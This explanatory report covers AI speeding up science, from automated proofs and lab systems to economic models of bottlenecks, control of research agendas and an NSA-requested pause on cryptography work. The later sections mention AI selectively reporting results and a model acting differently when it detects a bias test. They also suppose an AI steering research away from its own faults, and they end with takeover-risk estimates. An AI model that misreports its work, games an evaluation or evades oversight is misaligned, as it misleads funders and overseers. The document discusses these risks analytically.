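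A long proof also requires its author to ask smaller questions, such as which intermediate result would help. In an interview in March, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that solving something like the Riemann hypothesis would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof should contain ideas that other people can use, and Ord's distinction would look less sharp. But Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it does.

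Some evidence suggests that AI can choose smaller questions for itself. The zeta result in August was a by-product of a person's request. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work, while another Anthropic employee and Claude produced a version that passed a Lean check. Noticing an unexpected result and pursuing it is part of good research, though it is a smaller achievement than founding a field.

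In machine learning, the ideas have been less impressive. The AI Scientist's team lists naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures. The agents in the shadow evaluations proposed the same initial ideas as experts, but had little to offer when those ideas failed. Fujimura's agent chose its own questions, and reviewers found the answers partly predictable.

AI companies report that AI works more independently in their own laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The article also reports Anthropic's statement that people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction when Claude does incremental work.

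That percentage gives every decision equal weight. If a person decides to study a certain training method and Claude then makes 99 choices about settings and experiments, the person has made 1% of the decisions but determined what the project is about. Anthropic's statement also covers only the work between major changes of approach, so it is weak evidence about who would come up with the next major change.

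The best evidence against Ord would be an AI-generated research question that many other researchers went on to study. Even if a model has already generated one, that evidence would take years to appear, because a question becomes important through the work that follows it.

### Laboratories and datasets

Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker. An AI system can have a hypothesis tested in a laboratory, but somebody still has to judge whether the experiment measured the right thing. Published systems have planned and run experiments, but interpreting the results remains a common weakness.

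At the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, software chose recipes for inorganic compounds, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified the products from their X-ray patterns. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the software had predicted. As with the agents in the shadow evaluations, the laboratory work ran well, but the conclusions didn't hold up.

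Kosmos is a system for analysing data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad goal, and for up to 12 hours it alternates between analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues tested it more systematically by having independent scientists check statements from its reports.

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
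| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

A report in which about four in five statements are accurate can still be useful to an expert, who can follow up the promising parts, but it is much less useful as a finished paper. If a conclusion depended on five statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being accurate, all five would be right only about 32% of the time (0.794⁵). The errors may not be independent, but a long argument still needs more reliable steps than a list of suggestions does.

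Some AI systems have produced promising laboratory results with people carrying out the experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system proposed helping cells in the retina clear away waste, suggested drugs to test and analysed the results. It identified ripasudil, an eye drug already used for glaucoma, which improved waste clearance in cultured cells, but only a clinical trial could show whether it helps patients.

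OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model designed batches of experiments, received the measurements and designed the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the proteins cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. People had chosen a goal that the laboratory could measure directly, similar to the speed records that AI sets in machine learning.

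In all of these fields, how much people can trust an autonomous result depends heavily on who or what checks it, and the strongest check among the cases below was in mathematics. In every case, people set at least the general direction and AI did much of the work.

| Field and project | Who chose the question | Who did the work | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: The AI Scientist | People set the theme; AI chose the ideas | AI, with people selecting outputs | Blind reviewers and the system's developers |
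| Machine learning: InnovationEval | People | AI | Epoch AI's researchers |
| Machine learning: shadow evaluations | Authors of the original papers | AI | Authors of the original papers |
| Mathematics: Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, run by independent mathematicians |
| Mathematics: zeta result of August 2026 | AI, while working on a person's request | AI | Anthropic's mathematicians and Lean |
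| Social data: Fujimura's five papers | AI, within a broad area that Fujimura set | AI | Another AI model, which re-ran the analysis |
| Data analysis: Kosmos | People set a goal; AI formed hypotheses | AI | Independent scientists |
| Materials science: A-Lab | People | Software and robots | Outside chemists, who rejected the main claim |
| Medicine: Robin | People chose the disease; AI chose the approach | AI planned and analysed; people did the experiments | Tests on cultured cells |
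| Biotechnology: GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | AI designed the experiments; the automated laboratory ran them | Laboratory measurements |

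## What limits progress once research labour is cheap

Cheap AI researchers would speed up science only until something else became scarce. They might run out of easy discoveries, or have to wait for a step that AI can't shorten, such as a clinical trial. Economists have long measured how quickly discoveries get harder to make, and some now also model the steps that delay a project.

### How hard ideas have become to find

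In the standard account, growth is the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that research productivity had fallen in almost every area it examined. Research productivity here means the percentage growth that each researcher adds to something measurable, such as crop yields or the output of the whole economy. The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, had kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

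| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2007 | 9-fold | 11-fold |
| Breast cancer survival | 1975 to 2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |

Most of these figures are based on research spending rather than headcounts. Bloom and colleagues divided that spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers it could have paid for. For breast cancer, they counted publications on clinical trials instead.

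The falls look so steep partly because the study measures progress as percentage growth. A 35% increase adds far more transistors to a modern chip than it did to a 1975 chip, but both count as the same amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The results also depend on what counts as research. Research productivity in cotton fell almost fourfold when they counted only seed research, but rose when they included research on pests and weeds. In drugs, a late recovery had reduced the fall to fivefold by 2014. Less able recruits may explain part of the overall decline, as Ekerdt and Wu argue.

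Across the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year, so the number of researchers had to double roughly every 14 years to keep growth steady. If AI multiplied research labour by ten, it would offset about 45 years of decline at that rate. The gain would probably run out sooner, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute this account. In four decades of data on American firms, patents per unit of research spending rose, while the part of firms' growth that patents didn't explain fell. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets, where innovative firms struggle to win customers. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that a large number of AI researchers is what growth needs if Bloom is right, but could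 produce inventions that the economy is slow to use if Fort is right.

Patents are a weak measure of ideas, since a company can split one invention into several patents. Slow markets can't easily explain the extra researchers in the chip industry, where Bloom measured the chips themselves. But Fort's result, if it holds, would be good news for science in one respect, because the shortage would come after the discovery.

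### Jones's model

Bloom's equation treats research as a single activity. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, divides it into tasks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. His formula for the rate of progress is

*Ż* = ζ*Z*^φ [∫₀¹ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

*Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival from a heart condition, and *Ż* is how fast it improves. *r*(*j*) is the output of task *j*, and the integral runs over all tasks. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises.

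The effect of AI then depends on γ, the share of tasks that machines can do; *M*, the machines' average productivity at those tasks; and θ, which sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The part of the formula in square brackets, raised to the power 1/θ, is a kind of average of the task outputs, and a lower θ gives more weight to the lowest ones. At θ = 1 it is an ordinary average, at 0 a geometric mean, and at −1 a harmonic mean, in which the slowest tasks dominate.

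Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to take up 80% of a project's time and does them 100 times faster. If each task has to finish before the next can start, the project now takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it is 1/0.208 = 4.8 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and it corresponds to θ = −1. If tasks can partly replace one another, for example because better analysis makes up for fewer experiments, a weighted geometric mean gives a speed-up of 100^0.8, or about 40 times. If they can replace one another completely, the speed-up is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2, or about 80 times.

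| How the tasks combine | θ | AI does 80% | AI does 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each must finish before the next starts | −1 | 4.8 times | 17 times |
| They partly replace one another | 0 | 40 times | 79 times |
| They fully replace one another | 1 | 80 times | 95 times |

In the top row, increasing AI's share of the project from 80% to 95% more than triples the overall speed, because the slow part shrinks from a fifth to a twentieth. Making AI another ten times faster with its share still at 80% would only raise the speedup from 4.8 to 4.98.

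Jones's own results are higher, because his laboratory can move its money. Once AI makes 80% of the tasks cheap, the laboratory can spend most of its budget on the remaining 20%. If every task cost the same before and AI now does its share at a hundredth of the cost, his model with θ = −1 gives

1/(0.8 × √(1/100) + 0.2)² = 12.8 times the progress.

The estimate of 12.8 is better if spending more, for instance on extra technicians, can speed up the remaining tasks. If those tasks take a fixed time regardless of spending, 4.8 is the better estimate.

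His general result compares progress before and after an advance in AI:

ϑ = [λ^(−*b*) × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ × *s* + ρ(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

Here ϑ is the multiple by which progress speeds up, λ is the multiple by which machines improve, and ρ is the fraction of people's current tasks that people still do. The non-labour share of research spending, *s*, is about a third in the United States. If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely productive, the formula reduces to (2ρ/3)^(−2).

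| Share of people's current tasks that AI takes over | Most that progress could speed up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These figures are generous upper limits because they assume that every machine, including telescopes and centrifuges, improves without limit. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the 2.25 in the top row drops to 1.44. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do to speed up progress tenfold.

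The conclusion depends heavily on θ. Jones uses the median of about −1 from an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately in hundreds of fields. That study looked at how people's abilities combine in a team, so applying its estimate to AI is an assumption. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one task achieves little, but it is weaker evidence about AI that improves most tasks at once, which no earlier research tool did.

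AI's share of tasks can also rise quickly. On PaperBench, a 2025 test of replicating machine learning papers, the best model managed 21% of the tasks. If AI did 21% of a project's work at 100 times human speed, the whole project would go only 1.26 times as fast. By mid-2026, agents did all the engineering in Kirgis's shadow evaluations, though they still failed at choosing what to try next. Progress may therefore seem barely affected for years and then speed up sharply as AI takes over the last few tasks.

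### Slow steps in different fields

Jones expects that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where nearly every task is mental work. He expects a much smaller effect in fields that depend on experiments.

| Field | Slow step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development | Tests on cells, animals and people | Choosing drugs and finding suitable patients | Waiting for long-term effects |
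| Ageing and ecology | Animal and field studies | Choosing the most informative experiments | Lifespans and seasons |
| Crop science | Growing plants | Predicting which crosses will do well | Harvests in real weather |
| Particle physics and astronomy | Accelerators and telescopes | Designing instruments and reanalysing old data | Construction and observing time |
| Materials science | Making and testing samples | Screening by simulation and running robots overnight | Wear over years of use |
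| Economics | Permission to use official data | Writing applications and code | The data owner's decision |

Clinical trials show why some delays can shrink and others can't. Suppose researchers need to see 300 heart attacks among their patients to tell whether a drug prevents them, and 1% of patients have one each year. A trial of 10,000 people would take three years, and a trial of 30,000 would take one. AI could also cut the trial to one year by finding 10,000 people whose risk is 3% a year. But to learn whether the drug causes harm after five years, researchers have to wait five years, unless an early sign, such as a blood test result, reliably predicts the harm, and they would first need long trials to show that it does.

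Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. The review *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes him and names experiments and clinical trials as steps that could hold back the gains for a long time. His forecast is plausible for finding a molecule but not for testing it on people. If finding the molecule took four of the ten years and testing took six, finding it instantly would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast.

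Delays matter less when many projects can run side by side. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds and AI doubles that rate by picking better candidates, the same number of trials will produce twice as many successful drugs, even though each takes as long as before. Delays matter most when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because only three five-year experiments can run in sequence before 2041.

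Simulation could replace some experiments, but only where people already know the underlying laws or have plenty of data. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had spent decades working out many of them in the laboratory. Nobody has comparable data on how a whole human body responds to a new drug. A superintelligence might learn more from each experiment than people do, and so need fewer, but nobody knows how many fewer.

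Robots can work through the night and run many experiments at once, but they can also move the bottleneck elsewhere. At the A-Lab, the hard part was working out what the robots had made. Building large instruments is harder to speed up. AI might design a cheaper accelerator, but people or robots would still have to dig the tunnel and make the magnets. Jones also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers took over key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important work.

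People can change rules, unlike the other causes of delay. An American economist who wants to use census records has to get a project approved, go through a secure data centre and then clear the results for release. AI could write the application in minutes, but officials would still have to decide. Governments can move much faster when they want to. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within about a year of the virus's discovery, partly because companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another. Infections were also so common that the trials got answers quickly, which no regulator can arrange for a rare disease. And some delays exist to catch harmful drugs, so shortening them risks letting more of them through.

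### What has sped up so far

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) used public records to look for a change in the pace of discoveries. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, who led the study, had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and they warn that mistakes probably remain. They found the sharpest acceleration in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, flaws that hackers can exploit.

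| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Only a small share of the flaws found in Firefox and Microsoft products are credited to AI, so the cause of the increase there is less certain. The more serious categories of flaw generally grew less. Across all software, recorded flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. This gap may narrow, because exploitation can lag discovery by months or years. So far, as with papers, the total has grown faster than the number of discoveries known to matter in practice.

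METR considered acceleration likely in mathematics but called its evidence weak. It had found only three problems from five well-known lists that were solved with AI in 2026. That judgement was soon out of date, because AI solved famous problems in the autumn.

METR followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and work on the theoretical limit on how fast a computer can multiply matrices. Surprisingly, none showed a clear change of pace. Stockfish had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013, and no language model had contributed to those gains. The matrix record is an exponent that describes how computing time grows with the size of the matrices. It fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but six improvements after 2010 together lowered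 it by only 0.0024.

Slow experiments can't explain this, because researchers can test most of these algorithms on a computer. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, that AI may be worse at some kinds of discovery, or that companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy would fit METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Another possibility is that these efforts are old and people have already found the easy improvements, as Bloom's account would predict. The figures stop in August, so they can't show whether the newer models have changed the pattern.

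Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed about 70,000 arXiv papers and found no clear rise in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper after ChatGPT appeared. Authors appeared on more papers, but mostly because teams had grown. He also had AI models check 4,800 proofs, expecting fewer mistakes now that authors could use AI to catch them. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before. Brand suspects that many authors still don't use AI to check their proofs, and that researchers' limited attention, physical testing and the price of the best models also hold science back. His measures wouldn't show whether results had become more important, and they mostly cover the period before 2026's AI systems.

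Evidence from laboratory science is thinner. Scannell, in a chapter for the OECD, reports that several measures show a long decline in new drugs per dollar of research. He warns that averages can mislead because most new drugs offer only marginal benefits and a few bring in most of the revenue. Drug approvals are also a poor early test of AI, since a drug that a language model proposed in 2025 would normally still be years from approval. Jones thinks AlphaFold has not by itself sped up drug design very much, although its makers won a Nobel prize for it.

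Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT student, reported that materials scientists using AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. MIT later reviewed the paper and concluded that it should be "withdrawn from public discourse", according to a comment on the forum post *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* The figures had been among the most striking evidence of faster discovery in a laboratory science, but they can't be relied on now.

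### Acemoglu and the growth economists

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, is the best-known sceptic. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied the share of work that AI could affect (20%), the share of that work where using AI would be profitable (23%) and the average cost saving (14.4%) to get a rise of 0.66% over ten years. He then cut this to 0.53% because some of the work is hard to learn and has no objective measure of success.

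Other economists have used similar formulas and reached very different answers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them.

| Economists | Gain in productivity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 0.7% | 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 13.4% | 6 years |

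Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's mainly because they assume that AI can affect three times as much work and would be profitable to use in twice the share of that work. Neither estimate settles the argument about science. Acemoglu left out any revolutionary effect on the process of science because he thought such advances were unlikely within ten years. His 0.66% therefore assumes that AI won't transform science, so it can't be used as evidence that AI won't.

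Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast him with Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Bloom's co-authors. In 2024 Jones used a thought experiment to explore how much risk would be justified if AI took over innovation and raised economic growth to perhaps 10% a year. If machines can produce ideas, the supply of human researchers no longer limits growth.

Charles Jones has since become more cautious about timing. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which AI automates the production of ideas as well as goods, but "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else, slow growth. Agrawal and colleagues report preliminary results in which output is only 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. In an example from Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk on the model, infinite productivity in today's software tasks raises output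 by only about 2%. The optimists and Acemoglu now disagree less about the next decade than about what comes after it.

A small acceleration would still matter over a long enough period. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

Two years into Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, his judgement about science already looks wrong in mathematics, where AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and resolved dozens of other famous problems. He could reply that he was writing about the economy, and that these proofs haven't made anyone more productive outside mathematics. In an essay from July 2026, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese, he argued that AI's benefits had yet to appear in productivity statistics and that AI would fully replace less than 5% of work within ten years.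 But in October, in an exchange that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he called the technology "potentially very important and transformative".

The ten-year limit also helps his case. A drug that AI discovers in 2027 could still be in trials in 2034, so AI could transform medical research within his decade but have little effect on the economy until later. The forecast for 2041 covers seven more years, which is enough time for some of those drugs to reach patients but not for many rounds of long experiments.

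Charles Jones expects the large gains only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. One that he names in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is deciding which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This needs no laboratory, but people still have to do it, even though computers can invert a matrix almost instantly.

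## Who would decide what gets researched

Choosing which hypothesis to test, Charles Jones's weak link, is also a source of power. Scientists now share that power with their funders. A researcher proposes a question, other experts review the proposal, and a funding agency, university or company decides whether to support it. If AI does most of the work, whoever directs the AI could make many of these choices at once. Control could move to the companies that own the best models and chips, to governments, or to AI systems themselves.

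### Companies that own the models

A company with a leading model decides what the model works on, who else can use it and which results to publish. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees at leading companies consider certain models too powerful ever to release. This caution may be justified, but it means that a company's own staff can investigate questions that university researchers can't.

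Computing costs widen the gap between companies and university laboratories. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents were spending over $7,000 a day by the end of August. At that rate, a university laboratory would use up a $250,000 annual grant in 36 days. Prices for any given task tend to fall, so the laboratory might afford the same work later, but by then the companies would have moved on to something else.

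AI companies also have a reason to choose problems that the public has heard of. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis impresses investors more than an obscure calculation that ten specialists need. Anthropic released its proof in the week it went public, according to the listing date in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). The timing doesn't show that investors influenced the choice of problem, because Levent Alpöge had been preparing for it since he was a student. The 706 results that OpenAI released in October also can't all have been on famous problems. But companies talk mostly about the famous ones, so outsiders know little about how they divide their computing power between famous problems and others.

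Companies would still not fund some research if AI made it cheaper, because the results would earn too little. Suppose a drug for a disease that affects poor farmers would cost $50 million to discover and $100 million to test, and would bring in $20 million. If AI made discovery free, the loss would shrink from $130 million to $80 million, and still no company would develop the drug. Companies also have a reason to avoid some questions, such as whether their products harm users.

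The worry is much greater if one company gets far ahead, because it could set the research agenda for most of science and use the discoveries to extend its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a risk.

People usually reply that competition would help. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed, argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition makes secrets harder to keep, since rivals with similar models tend to find similar things, but it does less for the farmers because every competitor has the same reason to ignore them.

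### Governments as funders

Governments can pay for research that has no buyer, and they can also supply the computing power. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and access to models, some of it donated by technology companies. Reviewers choose the projects, so a public body has a say in what the computers are used for. But if AI companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, as Peter Wildeford estimates, even a hundredfold increase for university researchers would leave the companies with about 100 times as much.

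Funders' rules affect research agendas too. Since September 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each scientist and refused those that AI has substantially written. That keeps people formally in charge of proposing questions, but the agency can't easily tell whether a person or an AI thought of an idea. Funders can also stop research, as the US government did from 2014 to 2017 when it paused funding for certain experiments that might have made influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause did not apply to privately funded work, which is a serious gap if private companies own the best AI systems for research.

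### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A faster way to solve one of these problems is a mathematical discovery that could also be used as a weapon to break the encryption.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Other findings worried the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling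 officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA was behind pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, adds that Google also paused. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a basis for newer encryption, on 30 November, so either the pause didn't cover that work or the company had already finished it.

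The companies' own account is more guarded. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but cited an argument against slowing legitimate research.

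Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, made that argument. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers on when to disclose dangerous findings, but she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery down. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

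She makes a strong case against a lasting ban and a weaker one against a short delay. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If a rival could repeat a discovery as soon as its models caught up, keeping it secret would gain about three months. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so three months would help but might not be enough. A pause also stops defenders from finding other weaknesses.

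The NSA is considering tighter rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first, according to Geo News. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because no one can maintain a monopoly over math, and foreign companies would do the research instead.

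Giving the NSA a first look would also create a conflict of interest. The agency could use a new weakness for its own eavesdropping, and the public couldn't tell whether it was keeping the weakness secret for safety or for its own use. VandeHei reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

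In the NSA's defence, it warned the public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. VandeHei thinks the government and the companies handled the problem well, and Altman calls encryption a special case in which the government is right to decide "who sees what when". But much of encryption rests on number theory, so a broad rule about code-breaking could also apply to mathematicians who have no interest in breaking codes.

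### How AI systems could come to steer

AI could end up setting research agendas without anyone deciding that it should. A scientist might begin by asking a model to improve her proposal, then ask it for ideas, and later let it rank them. If the suggestions keep working, checking them starts to seem like a waste of time. Eventually the research depends on concepts she never learned. She can still reject a proposal, but she approves it because the last twenty went well and she no longer has a reason to refuse.

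Most scientists still choose what to research. Liao and colleagues found that academic users of ChatGPT usually supplied the research idea themselves. Fujimura's agent, by contrast, chose its own questions within a broad area. Mills quotes Amodei as saying in November 2024 that AI systems would become the principal investigators and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

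A model could distort a research agenda even without hostile aims. Suppose training has left it with a slight bias toward projects that produce quick results, and it has to shortlist five of 200 proposals. Half are quick and half slow, they are equally good on average, and their quality follows a bell curve. If the model adds half a standard deviation to the score of every quick project, quick projects will make up about 77% of the shortlist on average, compared with 60% if it were picking 100 proposals. Tougher selection makes a small bias matter more, and a person who reads only the shortlist will see five good proposals and no sign of the bias.

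Selective reporting, which Epoch AI saw in its test of invention, could have a similar effect. A funder that relied on flattering reports would give more money to whichever line of research looked successful, and the next projects would build on misleading results. In the worst case, an AI system with aims of its own could steer people away from research into its faults, or towards discoveries that gave it more power.

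People could guard against this by having a rival company's model rank the same proposals, reading a random sample of the rejected ones, and reserving part of the budget for ideas that AI ranked poorly. But models from different companies may share a bias if they were trained on similar text with similar rewards. Human committees have biases too, including a preference for famous names, but researchers could measure a model's bias far more precisely by giving it thousands of invented proposals that differ only in the applicant's name or the project's length. This test would be unreliable if the model detected it and behaved differently.

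### A century of discoveries in a few years

Slow or mistaken choices become more dangerous when discoveries arrive quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, they write, while the total thinking that AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast. As long as AI does little of the research, its growth hardly changes the combined effort of humans and AI, so the acceleration could seem sudden.

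Even a much slower growth rate than theirs illustrates this. If AI research labour starts at 1% of human research labour and grows tenfold a year, while human labour grows 5%, total labour rises by 14% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would rise by less than labour wherever experiments are slow.

If the last hundred years were compressed into ten, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. People wouldn't think or negotiate ten times faster, so it would be like living through the actual century awake for only 100 minutes a day. The dangers that could arrive in quick succession include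 new bioweapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has yet imagined.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help with some decisions. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, but they worry that some of the hardest choices will come before anyone has an adviser they can trust. Control of the research agenda matters here because it affects the order of discoveries, and a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives a year before an engineered virus than a year after.

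The cryptography episode is a small test of their argument. Institutions responded within months, but cryptographers had already spent years preparing the replacement standards, so officials could tell everyone what to do. The next dangerous discovery may have no ready defence. In the essay *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects AI to bring a succession of urgent, overlapping problems of this kind.

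Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is more worried about AI itself. In a lecture in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

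Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports another of Christiano's estimates, a one-in-three chance that without a slowdown AI could be capable of overthrowing the government within a year. The two figures are compatible, since AI that could take over might not do so. Christiano doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find a better method while improving itself. People would then rely on AI to direct the research into whether AI can be trusted, the field where approving work they didn't understand would be most dangerous.

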